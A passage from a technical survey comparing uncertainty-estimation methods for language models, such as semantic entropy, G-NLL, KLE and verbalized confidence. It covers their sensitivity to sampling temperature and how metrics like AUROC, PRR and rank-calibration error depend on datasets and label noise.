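KLE's AUROC is below 0.5 throughout, so it tends to rank wrong answers as less uncertain than right ones. Its AUROC also falls as the temperature rises, while those of similar methods rise. The simplest explanation is that the sign of KLE's uncertainty score is reversed. Flipping the sign would give KLE an AUROC of 0.816 at T = 1.4, level with DegMat. On TriviaQA at the same temperature, its AUROC would be 0.845, above Inv-Entropy's 0.810.

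Another measure in the paper supports this explanation. Song and colleagues propose scoring a method by how often its uncertainty rises when the temperature does, which requires no reference answers. On TriviaQA, when the temperature was raised from 0.3 to 1.4, Inv-Entropy's uncertainty rose for 93 per cent of questions, semantic entropy's for 26 per cent and KLE's for 1 per cent. Because KLE is an entropy and almost never rose with temperature, its scores were probably recorded with the scale reversed.

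This measure has a serious weakness as a general test of uncertainty methods, however. G-NLL would score zero because the greedy answer and its original probabilities are the same at every temperature, yet G-NLL can still be good at detecting errors. Semantic entropy also does badly, partly because ties count as failures.

### Using several temperatures at once

One response to this problem is to tune the temperature. In *Monte Carlo Temperature*, Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) found that the best temperature for semantic entropy depends on both the model and the dataset. For Falcon-40B, it was 0.6 on TriviaQA and 0.3 on the arithmetic problems of SVAMP. For Falcon-7B-Instruct, it was 1.0 on TriviaQA.

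Tuning therefore has to be repeated for every combination, and it needs labelled questions each time. Trying ten temperatures with five samples on 1,000 questions takes 50,000 generated answers for each pair of model and dataset. A comparison can also be unfair if researchers tune the temperature for their own method and leave the others at a default. Even a shared temperature can favour one method, as the results for Inv-Entropy and DegMat show.

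Cecere and colleagues propose drawing a different temperature for each sample:

1. Choose a range of temperatures, which in their experiments was 0.1 to 1.0.
2. Draw one temperature from that range for each sample.
3. Generate each sample at its own temperature.
4. Compute the uncertainty from the samples as usual.

The experiments drew five temperatures without replacement from the five values 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.0. Every question therefore got the same fixed mixture of all five temperatures, and only their order was random.

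They tested it with four models and four question sets, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged answers sampled at T = 0.1. The benchmark was an "oracle", the fixed temperature that scored best on the test set. They also compared two strategies that need no tuning on the model and dataset being tested. One used the temperature that had done best on average for other models and datasets, and the other picked a fixed temperature at random.

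The table gives each method's average shortfall in AUROC relative to the oracle, as a percentage, based on the paper's case-by-case results.

| Method | Mixed temperatures | Best average temperature | Random fixed temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 2.3 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Number of meaning groups | 2.3 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Semantic entropy | 3.0 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Entropy ignoring meaning | 3.1 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
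| P(True) | 9.2 | 8.6 | 6.5 |
| All cases | 3.8 | 5.3 | 5.9 |

Mixing temperatures was the best of the three strategies for every method except P(True). Across all cases, it beat the fixed temperature that performed best on average 63 per cent of the time and a random fixed temperature 72 per cent of the time. For P(True), it did worse than a random fixed temperature in 10 of 12 cases. This version of P(True) lists sampled answers in its prompt, so the sampling temperature can affect it, but the paper does not explain why mixing would make it perform worse.

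Mixing temperatures can change how methods rank because it helps some and hurts others. For Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy beats P(True) by 0.754 to 0.738 with mixed temperatures, but P(True) wins by 0.768 to 0.728 with a random fixed temperature. Making the mixture standard would remove a setting that researchers could tune, but it would favor some methods over others.

Cecere and colleagues also report that the mixture is statistically on a par with the oracle at the 95 per cent level. But in the Mistral example, semantic entropy's AUROC drops from 0.824 with the oracle to 0.754 with the mixture, and failing to detect a difference of that size does not show that the two are equivalent. The comparison also unfairly favours the oracle, because choosing the best of several scores on the test set partly selects for luck.

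### Fitting the temperature to the model first

Lamb and colleagues use temperature to correct the model's token probabilities before measuring uncertainty. If a model gives its preferred token a probability of 0.9 but is right only 70 per cent of the time, its probabilities are too extreme. With two possible tokens, a temperature of about 2.6 would lower 0.9 to 0.7.

They fit a single temperature τ for each model and dataset, usually by making the reference answers as likely as possible:

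τ* = the value of τ that minimises −Σ log p(reference token; τ)

This took about 60,000 training questions per dataset, plus 2,000 for choosing training settings and 2,000 for testing. They then computed the uncertainty from ten answers sampled at the fitted temperature. The fitted temperatures ranged from 1.00 to 2.41, and many were above the range that Cecere and colleagues tested.

The table shows AUROCs for discrete semantic entropy with Qwen2.5-7B and greedy judged answers. The column labels for the fixed temperatures follow the paper.

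| Dataset | Fixed, T = 1.0 | Fixed, T = 0.5 | Fitted | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.755 | 0.833 | 0.849 | 1.80 |
| Natural Questions | 0.690 | 0.749 | 0.758 | 2.41 |
| SQuAD | 0.590 | 0.653 | 0.707 | 1.75 |

It would be odd for 0.5 to work better than 1.0 when the fitted value is 1.75 or more. The calibration errors on TriviaQA show the same pattern, at 0.308 for the setting labelled 1.0, 0.165 for 0.5 and 0.080 for the fitted temperature. Swapped labels on the two fixed settings would explain this, because both measures would then improve steadily as the temperature rose. The fitted temperature does best either way, but these columns are not a reliable basis for choosing between 0.5 and 1.0.

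Fitting the temperature has a clear advantage over tuning it on test scores, because fitting follows a stated rule and uses separate data. But it doesn't always give the best AUROC. On Natural Questions, the entropy based on length-normalised probabilities scored 0.737 at the fitted temperature and 0.745 at one of the fixed temperatures. Lamb and colleagues also selected the training settings separately for each way of computing confidence, so the temperatures for Qwen on TriviaQA range from 1.32 to 2.07. This procedure treats the methods equally, but they no longer use the same samples.

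### Which methods should be sensitive to temperature

Sequence probability, G-NLL and perplexity should not change with the sampling temperature if the judged answer is decoded greedily and the software reports probabilities before the temperature adjustment. The same applies to a probe that reads the hidden state for that answer, and to the basic form of P(True). Stated confidence is also unaffected if the model generates it greedily. If the model samples it, the number can vary, which may explain some of the erratic scores for stated confidence in the table from Song and colleagues.

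Methods that measure disagreement among samples should be the most sensitive to temperature. These include both forms of semantic entropy, the number of meaning groups, and DegMat. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) found this for a form of semantic entropy adapted to function calls. Lowering T from 1.0 to 0.5 reduced its AUROC by up to 0.09, and raising T from 1.0 to 1.5 increased it by up to 0.04.

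The multiple-choice method from Cao and colleagues should fall in between, because it depends on whether an alternative answer appears among the samples but not on how often. If the temperature is so low that no alternatives appear, the method becomes little more than P(True). In their experiments, removing the samples lowered the method's AUROC from 0.927 to 0.832 for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA.

Evidence that methods keep the same ranking across temperatures comes mainly from methods that examine one response. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) tested statistics computed from a response's token probabilities, using Phi-3.5-Mini on 500 mathematics problems at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. Sums over the whole response, such as total negative log-probability, were among the best at every temperature, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.84. Averages such as perplexity improved as the temperature rose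 but still scored lower. The experiment did not compare these statistics with semantic entropy, where a change in ranking would be more likely.

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of long scientific answers, argues that temperature mainly changes how much responses vary and does not affect whether uncertainty scores are comparable. The paper therefore omits a temperature sweep, which would have required 685,000 generations for each value. That number is a good reason to limit the sweep, but the argument does not hold for methods based on disagreement, because they measure this variation. A small sweep on a subset of questions would have tested the assumption with far fewer generations.

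## One answer with token probabilities against many answers without them

G-NLL uses the token probabilities of one greedy answer, so neither the number of samples nor their temperature affects it. Discrete semantic entropy uses several sampled answers, so it depends on both, but it doesn't need token probabilities. A comparison of the two therefore also compares methods that need different amounts of compute and different access to the model.

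### The argument for a single answer

Aichberger and colleagues derive both G-NLL and predictive entropy as the average loss when the model's distribution p is used to predict an answer y drawn from p. A loss of −log p(y) leads to predictive entropy. A loss of 0 when y is the most likely answer and 1 otherwise leads to G-NLL, which is easier to estimate because it depends on only one answer. If greedy decoding doesn't find the most likely answer, the G-NLL estimate is too high.

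However, the derivation treats each wording as a separate answer. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "It's Paris" 0.4, G-NLL is 0.69, even though the model gives their shared meaning a probability of 0.9. Applying the 0-or-1 loss to meanings would give an uncertainty of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Self-consistency estimates the probability of a meaning by sampling answers and taking the share that fall in the largest meaning group. This estimate is rough, whereas G-NLL uses the exact probability of one wording. G-NLL should do best when a model has few ways to word the same answer.

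Santilli and colleagues found that semantic entropy tracked correctness better than sequence probability when answers were full sentences and an LLM judged them. Cao and colleagues tested greedy answers on TriviaQA and found that sequence probability outperformed even semantic entropy, which used eight additional samples.

Ciosek and colleagues could not test G-NLL because the protocol they followed does not include a greedy answer, so they used the likelihood of the low-temperature answer instead. The substitution probably changed the scores little. Low-temperature sampling mostly departs from the greedy choice when two tokens are almost equally likely, and the negative logarithms of their probabilities are then close. For probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, they are 0.67 and 0.71.

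### A test on function calls

Function calls leave little room for rewording. The model receives a user's request and descriptions of the available functions, and writes a call such as `calculate_triangle_area(base=10, height=5)` for a program to run. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* compared uncertainty methods on 1,000 such requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, using eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. The researchers judged the greedy answer and drew ten samples at T = 1 for semantic entropy. A program compared each call's structure with the reference, so they needed no LLM judge.

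Semantic entropy needed a different way to group answers when the answers were function calls. With the usual entailment model, its AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.60, compared with 0.75 when only identical strings counted as equivalent. The best version groups calls that have the same structure and ignores the order of the arguments. G-NLL was also adapted to count only tokens that reflect a real choice, such as a function name or a parameter value, and to leave out those that the syntax dictates.

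The table shows mean AUROCs over the eight models. Each value in the last two columns is the default score plus the change from the paper's sensitivity tests, so it may be off by 0.01 because of rounding.

| Requests | G-NLL | G-NLL, chosen tokens | Semantic entropy, N = 10, T = 1 | Semantic entropy, T = 1.5 | Semantic entropy, N = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One function, one call | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
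| Several functions, one call | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| One function, several calls | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Several functions, several calls | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| All of the above | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| All, plus unanswerable requests | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

In the unanswerable requests, the only available function cannot do what is asked, so the model should make no call. The researchers kept only those where a model made a call anyway, which left 37 to 215 of the 240 requests, depending on the model.

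At the default settings, G-NLL leads in every row. The researchers also compared it with semantic entropy model by model on ten overlapping sets of requests. The median difference favoured G-NLL on all ten, but was statistically significant only on the two that included unanswerable requests. With only eight models, the test has little power and may well have missed a small advantage for G-NLL on the other sets. The gains from counting only chosen tokens were not significant on any set.

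Length does not explain G-NLL's lead. Token count alone had an AUROC of 0.61 on the four answerable types combined, probably because requests that need several calls are both longer and harder. Within each type, token count scored only 0.49 to 0.58, and G-NLL still came first on three types and second on the fourth.

### Why ten samples can miss a small doubt

The models assigned much higher probabilities to their tokens in function calls than in ordinary question answering, with an average of 0.97 compared with 0.71 on Natural Questions. Their samples also formed fewer meaning groups, an average of 3.4 instead of 6.4. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B wrongly added the argument `year=1882` to a call. All the samples meant the same thing, so semantic entropy could not detect the mistake, but the model had assigned lower probabilities to some of the mistaken tokens, which raised G-NLL.

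Suppose a call contains one uncertain choice, where the model gives its preferred option a probability of 0.95 and the only alternative 0.05. Ten samples will all agree 60 per cent of the time. When they do, discrete semantic entropy is 0, the same as for a call with no uncertainty, whereas G-NLL is always 0.05.

Raising the temperature to 1.5 lowers the preferred option's probability to 0.88, and ten samples then all agree only 27 per cent of the time. Thirty samples drawn at T = 1 all agree only 21 per cent of the time. This may be why a higher temperature helped in the study, and why using 30 samples raised the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.03. Going from 30 to 40 samples brought no further gain, and neither did temperatures above 1.5 on most sets.

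### What would make the comparison fair

With either change, semantic entropy matches plain G-NLL on the answerable requests or beats it by up to 0.02, so the result depends on which versions are compared. On the combined answerable set, G-NLL scores 0.76 and semantic entropy scores 0.72 when it groups only identical strings. Adapting both methods to function calls raises the scores to 0.78 for G-NLL and 0.74 for semantic entropy. Raising the temperature to 1.5 as well brings semantic entropy up to 0.78, level with G-NLL.

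That last comparison slightly favours semantic entropy, because 1.5 is the best of five temperatures tried on the test requests. But the researchers varied the temperature and the number of samples separately, so semantic entropy might have done better still with both changes. Choosing both settings together, on requests outside the test set, would address both problems.

Generation also took about 5.5 times as long for semantic entropy as for G-NLL, because semantic entropy needs samples in addition to the answer being judged. On four A100 graphics processors, generating greedy answers for all eight models took about 40 minutes, and generating ten samples took three hours.

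The choice of metric also matters. On the prediction rejection ratio, the metric from *LM-Polygraph*, semantic entropy beat plain G-NLL on all eight answerable sets when a system could reject up to 30 per cent of calls. On the combined set, semantic entropy scored 0.43 and plain G-NLL scored 0.40. When the system could reject up to 50 per cent, plain G-NLL led by 0.46 to 0.45. The version of G-NLL that counts only chosen tokens beat both methods, scoring 0.44 at the 30 per cent limit and 0.51 at the 50 per cent limit.

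A fair comparison would start from what a particular user has available. Someone with token probabilities and time for one answer can use G-NLL but not semantic entropy, while someone who can draw ten samples but sees no probabilities can use only semantic entropy. The AUROC gap between the two methods is of little practical use to either of them. It matters to someone with both probabilities and samples, but that person could also combine the two. CoCoA does this using sequence likelihood and the similarity between samples, but the study did not test it.

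### How much token probabilities help semantic entropy

Token probabilities seem to add little to semantic entropy once there are enough samples. McCabe and colleagues found nearly the same distributions over meanings with and without them. In the function-calling study, the two forms of semantic entropy had mean AUROCs within 0.01 of each other on every set of requests.

Repeated samples already contain much of the information in token probabilities. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, and ten samples split eight to two. Counting the samples gives the answers shares of 0.8 and 0.2. The usual formula with token probabilities adds up the probability of every sampled copy, which gives 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 and 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, or shares of 0.94 and 0.06. The formula therefore uses each answer's frequency twice, which has the same effect as halving the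 temperature. This lowers the entropy from 0.50 to 0.22, but it does not change how questions rank by entropy if each has only two possible answers.

With length-normalised probabilities, even the shares barely change. If both calls have six tokens, the shares become 0.83 and 0.17.

Token probabilities can still help in some cases. They considerably improved the Bayesian estimator of Ciosek and colleagues when there were only one or two samples. In the function-calling study, they also helped on one set with unanswerable requests, as measured by the error rate across all levels of rejection. On that measure, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than random, semantic entropy scored 0.41 with probabilities and 0.51 without.

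The entropy calculation may not matter much either. Self-consistency, which uses only the size of the largest group, matched or scored slightly below discrete semantic entropy on every set.

### One response can contain several answers

A method can also estimate uncertainty from a single response without token probabilities. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares 24 methods that use only the model's text. Wang and Zhang tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini on 500 questions from each of four datasets. The sampling methods drew five answers per question at temperature 1, and GPT-5.1 judged the open-ended answers.

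One of the best methods was verbalized probability distribution (VPD). The model gives several candidate answers, each with a probability, and includes "none of the above" so that the probabilities can sum to 1. The table gives average AUROCs for some of the methods over the three open-ended datasets and four models.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| SteerConf | 0.826 |
| VPD, five responses | 0.825 |
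| Stated confidence, five responses | 0.808 |
| KLE | 0.781 |
| VPD, one response | 0.771 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.761 |
| Inv-Entropy | 0.756 |
| Stated confidence, one response | 0.722 |

SteerConf prompts the model for an answer and a confidence several times, encouraging more or less caution each time, and gives higher scores to answers and confidences that stay the same across prompts. VPD, which asks the model to compare alternatives in a single response, did slightly better than semantic entropy with five samples, so comparing alternatives can partly replace sampling them.

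These methods do not all score the same answers. Semantic entropy, KLE and Inv-Entropy share one set of low-temperature answers, while VPD and SteerConf produce their own, so the AUROCs partly reflect differences in which answers were right. Wang and Zhang report that SteerConf also had the highest average accuracy, at 71.6 per cent. But the 12 accuracies they list for it average 69.0 per cent, slightly below the 69.6 per cent for the shared answers.

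KLE scored 0.781 here but did worse than chance in the temperature comparison by Song and colleagues, which supports the suspicion that its scale was reversed in their table. Inv-Entropy came first in their main results but last here among 11 sampling methods. Song and colleagues gave it 50 answers per question, while Wang and Zhang gave it five, which may explain much of the drop.

On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, semantic entropy averaged 0.692, while the best method, T3, scored 0.858. T3 has the model argue for each option before giving probabilities, so it works only when the options are known.

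Wang and Zhang did not include G-NLL or any other method that uses token probabilities, although the Qwen models have public weights. The study therefore cannot show whether one VPD response beats one greedy answer with its probabilities.

### Comparing the best method from each family

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) tested six methods that compare samples and two that use token probabilities: the lowest token probability in the answer and the length-normalised probability. They drew 15 samples for each of 1,000 questions from six datasets, using GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They also asked either the same model or another one whether the answer was correct.

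The table shows the best F1 score in each family for Gemini. F1 here measures decisions to accept or reject an answer. It is the harmonic mean of the share of accepted answers that are right and the share of right answers that the method accepts.

| Dataset | Comparing samples | Token probabilities | Asking a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (multiple choice) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AI2-ARC (multiple choice) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
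| NQ-Open (open questions) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| PopQA (open questions) | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

Methods that compare samples scored best on every dataset, but two of their six leads over token-probability methods are only 0.01. They also had more chances to score well, because their result on each dataset is the best of six methods, while the token-probability result is the best of two. The token-probability methods did not include G-NLL, so the table does not show how G-NLL compares with methods that use 15 samples.

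High F1 scores can also be misleading when most answers are right. Gemini answered 70 per cent of the SVAMP questions correctly, so accepting every answer would give an F1 score of 0.82. Scores of 0.86 and 0.89 are only 0.04 and 0.07 above that baseline, so the gap between them is larger than it looks. Asking a model to judge the answers scored below the baseline. The model could reply only "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure", which leaves many answers tied. On SVAMP, the best method that asked a model had an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.88 for discrete semantic entropy.

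### When answers run to thousands of tokens

Long answers create a different problem for token probabilities, because the product of the probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* analysed 685,000 responses from 12 open-weight models to science and mathematics questions. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on SVAMP to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. If every token had a probability of 0.99, the product would be about 0.06 for 286 tokens and about 3 in 100 billion for 2,403.

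Of the four methods tested, only the share of ten samples that reached the same answer was well calibrated. The others were stated confidence, P(True), and the product of the confidences for each token. That product was close to zero for nearly all responses, and P(True) was often close to 1 whether or not the answer was right.

This is strong evidence against reading those scores as probabilities of being correct, but it does not settle how well they rank answers, because two scores can both be close to zero and still be in the right order. The researchers reported AUROC but did not use it to choose between the methods. They also excluded methods whose scores do not run from 0 to 1, such as semantic entropy in its usual form.

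Using only the probability of the final answer avoids multiplying many token probabilities, but the reasoning before it may have determined that answer. In a separate experiment on multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the probability of the answer's letter. After reasoning, gpt-oss and Magistral models put nearly all the probability on one letter, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models left more on the other letters. A method that uses this probability could therefore work well on one family of reasoning models and badly on another.

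### What commercial models let researchers measure

Bouchard and Chauhan have no token-probability results for GPT-3.5 because the version they used did not return token probabilities. The function-calling study left out the leading models on its benchmark because the closed ones tend not to disclose these probabilities and the open ones were too large for the researchers' hardware.

Users also have limited control over temperature on some commercial models, including the recent Claude Opus and GPT-5 models mentioned earlier as judges. Wang and Zhang report a temperature of 0.1 for their single answers, but if GPT-5-mini had the same minimum of 1 as the GPT-5 graders, its answers must have been generated at a temperature of at least 1.

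Each restriction rules out different methods:

| What the provider withholds | What researchers can no longer compute | What they can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | G-NLL, perplexity, semantic entropy with probabilities, the original P(True) | Discrete semantic entropy, self-consistency, stated confidence |
| Temperature control | A greedy or low-temperature answer, tuned or mixed temperatures | Samples at the provider's setting |
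| Full text of the reasoning | Agreement between reasoning steps, the probability of the whole output | Agreement between final answers |

As a result, researchers often test different methods on different models. The function-calling and long-answer studies used only open-weight models, and those in the function-calling study had at most 12 billion parameters. Wang and Zhang included a commercial model but no token-probability methods. None of the four studies compared G-NLL with semantic entropy on a leading closed model, so they don't show whether G-NLL's small advantage on function calls would hold on such a model.

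### Using a second model as a stand-in

When a provider withholds token probabilities, an open-weight model can supply some. The researcher gives the open model the question and the closed model's answer, and computes

uncertainty = −Σ log q(token)

Here q is the probability that the second, open model gives each token of the answer, given the question and the preceding tokens. The score resembles G-NLL, but it measures how likely the second model would have been to write the answer. A correct answer can score badly because its wording is unusual or because the second model does not know the fact.

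Another option is to have the second model answer the question itself, then check whether the two answers agree. Wang and Zhang describe work by Xue and colleagues, who argue that comparing samples from one model may be close to its limit and found that even a weaker second model adds useful information. The second model probably helps because the first can repeat the same mistake in every sample, which gives a semantic entropy of zero, while the second may answer differently. But if both models have learned the same misconception, their agreement makes the wrong answer look more certain.

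A third approach trains a separate model to predict whether the closed model is right. APRICOT, one such method, uses only the question and the generated text. It groups similar questions, measures the closed model's accuracy in each group, and trains the predictor to output those accuracies. This requires answers from the closed model that are labelled right or wrong, and probably a new set when the provider replaces that model.

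## The same methods on easy, hard and ambiguous questions

AUROC can vary more with the choice of test questions than with the choice of method. Ciosek and colleagues compared six methods, four of which are estimators of semantic entropy. The table gives their results for Mistral with five samples per question.

| Dataset | Bayesian estimator | Range of the four entropy estimators | Range of all six methods |
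|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 0.880 | 0.855–0.880 | 0.645–0.880 |
| Natural Questions | 0.780 | 0.728–0.780 | 0.695–0.780 |
| SQuAD | 0.731 | 0.699–0.731 | 0.687–0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 0.691 | 0.684–0.691 | 0.647–0.691 |

The Bayesian estimator scores 0.189 higher on SVAMP than on TriviaQA, while the four entropy estimators never differ by more than 0.052 on the same dataset. If one paper reported only the best of the four on TriviaQA and another reported only the worst on SVAMP, the worst would appear better by 0.164. The choice of method matters more when the methods are less alike. On SVAMP, for example, sequence probability scores 0.235 below the Bayesian estimator.

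SVAMP gives the entropy estimators their highest scores and sequence probability its lowest, so it is not simply an easy dataset for detecting errors. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced KLE, reports the opposite pattern for semantic entropy. With Llama 2 70B, semantic entropy scored 0.62 on SVAMP, the lowest of five datasets, and 0.77 on TriviaQA, the highest. That paper used different models and an LLM judge instead of word overlap, and either difference could explain the reversal.

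Nikitin and colleagues tested 12 models on the five datasets, for 60 combinations. They noticed that the standard errors of the scores depended more on the model and the dataset than on the method, so they compared methods mainly by how often one beat another. They treated winning 62 per cent of the 60 comparisons as statistically significant. Counting wins stops a few datasets with large gaps from dominating the result, but a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.1. The test also assumes the 60 results are independent, although the models come from three families and answer the same questions.

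### How a model's accuracy affects AUROC

In principle, AUROC does not depend on accuracy, because it compares wrong answers with right ones in pairs, regardless of how many there are of each. Discarding half of the right answers at random would leave the expected AUROC unchanged. But a more accurate model makes different mistakes as well as fewer, so AUROC can still vary with accuracy in practice. Ielanskyi and colleagues report accuracies from 7 per cent, for a small Qwen model on BigCodeBench, to 96 per cent, for a larger one on SQuAD.

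AUROC estimates are noisier when few answers are wrong. With 1,000 questions and a true AUROC of 0.8, the standard error is about 0.014 if 500 answers are wrong, but between 0.02 and 0.03 if only 100 are.

High accuracy also makes labelling mistakes more damaging. Let f_r again be the share of false labels among the answers labelled right, and f_w the share among those labelled wrong. For random mistakes, the earlier formula from Santilli and colleagues then becomes

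measured AUROC = A(1 − f_r − f_w) + (f_r + f_w)/2

where A is the true AUROC. Accuracy enters through the two shares. If the model's accuracy is q and the correctness function flips each label with probability p, then

f_r = (1 − q)p / [(1 − q)p + q(1 − p)]

f_w = qp / [qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)]

Suppose the model is right 90 per cent of the time and the correctness function flips 10 per cent of the labels. Out of 1,000 answers, the function labels 90 of the 900 correct ones and 90 of the 100 incorrect ones as wrong, so half of the apparent errors are correct answers. The table shows the formula's results for a method with a true AUROC of 0.80.

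| Model accuracy | False share of "wrong" labels, 10% flipped | Measured AUROC, 10% flipped | Measured AUROC, 2% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 70% | 21% | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 68% | 0.59 | 0.72 |

An uncertainty method can therefore seem to get worse when researchers switch to a better model, even if the method and the judge are as good as before. Measured differences between methods also shrink. With 10 per cent of labels flipped, a true gap of 0.10 between two methods becomes 0.08 at 50 per cent accuracy and 0.05 at 90 per cent. Very hard datasets have the same problem, because the formula gives the same result for 10 per cent accuracy as for 90 per cent.

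### Rejection curves

Some papers measure how much a system improves by declining to answer. They remove the most uncertain answers first and plot the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share removed. The area under this accuracy–rejection curve, or AUARC, depends directly on the model's accuracy. If the uncertainty is uninformative, removing answers does not change the expected accuracy, so the area equals the accuracy q. If the uncertainty is perfect, every wrong answer goes first, and the area is

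q × (1 − ln q)

When a model answers 50 per cent of questions correctly, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve is 0.50 for an uncertainty method that ranks answers at random and 0.85 for one that ranks them perfectly. When the model answers 90 per cent correctly, random ranking already scores 0.90, which is higher than the score for perfect ranking on the harder dataset.

Nikitin and colleagues' results show how large this effect is. With Llama 2 70B, semantic entropy had similar AUROCs on the biomedical questions of BioASQ and on Natural Questions (0.74 and 0.71), but its AUARCs were 0.90 and 0.47. On BioASQ, the seven methods they tested ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 in AUROC but only from 0.89 to 0.92 in AUARC.

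The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) corrects for most of this by dividing the gain over random removal by the largest possible gain, so a useless method gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1 at any accuracy. It also accepts graded quality scores, so it needs no threshold for what counts as right. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) chose it partly for that reason in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, since earlier papers had set their thresholds rather arbitrarily.

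Between the two extremes, PRR still depends somewhat on accuracy. For example, a method that flags 60 per cent of the wrong answers and none of the right ones has an AUROC of 0.80 whatever the accuracy, but its PRR is 0.51 at 50 per cent accuracy and 0.59 at 90 per cent. PRR also depends on how many answers the evaluator is willing to remove, and papers set this limit differently.

### Rank-calibration

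Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, object to thresholds as well. When GPT-3.5 answered TriviaQA questions, sequence probability looked like the worst method with a ROUGE-L threshold below 0.2 and the best with one above 0.8. They also argue that AUROC and AUARC depend too much on how good the model is. This objection is much stronger for AUARC, which is their example, because a useless method has an expected AUROC of 0.5 however good the model is.

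Their alternative, rank-calibration, requires only that answers with higher uncertainty be worse on average. The rank-calibration error (RCE) measures departures from this rule:

1. Sort the answers by uncertainty and divide them into bins of equal size.
2. Compute the average correctness in each bin.
3. For each bin, find the share of other bins with lower uncertainty and the share with equal or higher correctness.
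4. Average the absolute difference between the two shares.

Suppose five bins, from least to most uncertain, have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3. The third and fourth bins are out of order, so each has a difference of 0.25. The other three have no difference, so the RCE, which is the average over the five bins, is 0.1.

RCE needs no threshold and works for any range of uncertainty values, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy differs between bins. If the five accuracies were 0.71, 0.70, 0.69, 0.68 and 0.67, the RCE would be 0, a perfect score, and the method would rank above the first one. Yet it would barely separate right answers from wrong ones. If answers in the same bin are treated as tied, its AUROC would be 0.52, against 0.73 for the first method.

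Binning also makes RCE values harder to interpret. In theory, a continuous score unrelated to correctness has an RCE of 0.5, but in a finite test set the bins fall in a random order and the estimated RCE averages about one-third.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration, as the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers given the same confidence. It can disagree with AUROC in either direction:

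- A method gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, and the model is right 90 per cent of the time. The ECE is 0, but the AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is tied.
- A method gives right answers 0.99 and wrong answers 0.98, and half the answers are right. The AUROC is 1, but the ECE is 0.495.

On a dataset where the model is right only half the time, the first method's ECE would rise to 0.4 and its AUROC would stay at 0.5. Calibration measured on easy questions is therefore a poor guide to calibration on hard ones. RCE and ECE can also disagree widely. Huang and colleagues proved that for any two values above 0 and up to 0.5, some confidence measure has the first as its RCE and the second as its ECE. However, a method with an RCE of 0 can be calibrated by rescaling its scores without changing their order.

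Rank-calibration does not remove the effect of the dataset. The table shows RCEs (lower is better) for Llama 2 7B Chat at T = 1.0, with ROUGE-L as the measure of correctness.

| Method | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.211 | 0.053 | 0.022 |
| DegMat | 0.035 | 0.179 | 0.027 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.069 | 0.210 | 0.051 |

DegMat is far better than sequence probability on Natural Questions and far worse on SQuAD. The length bias of ROUGE-L may contribute to this reversal, but it also appears, with smaller gaps, when correctness is measured with a BERT-based similarity score. The prompts may matter too, since those for SQuAD included the passage containing the answer and those for Natural Questions had no passage.

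### When several answers are right

Question sets differ in how many correct answers each question has, as well as in how accurately models answer them. If someone asks for an animal that lives in the desert, a model may give ten correct answers with equal probability. The semantic entropy is then ln 10, or about 2.30, which indicates high uncertainty even though every answer is right. Sequence probability has the same problem, since each answer has a probability of only 0.1.

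Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, built a dataset to test this. They started from questions with several answers, had GPT-5 rewrite each one in three ways, and had people check and correct the results. This produced 539 sets of three related questions:

- The single-answer version adds details so that only one answer fits.
- The multi-answer version accepts any one of several answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."
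- The ambiguous version removes a detail needed to answer the single-answer question, for instance by replacing the name of a region with "that region".

Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B answered all three versions, and GPT-5 judged their answers. Accuracy was similar on single-answer questions (65 to 69 per cent) and multi-answer ones (71 to 77 per cent). Answer lengths were similar too, so neither accuracy nor length is likely to explain much of the difference in scores. The table gives PRRs calculated with up to 75 per cent of answers removed.

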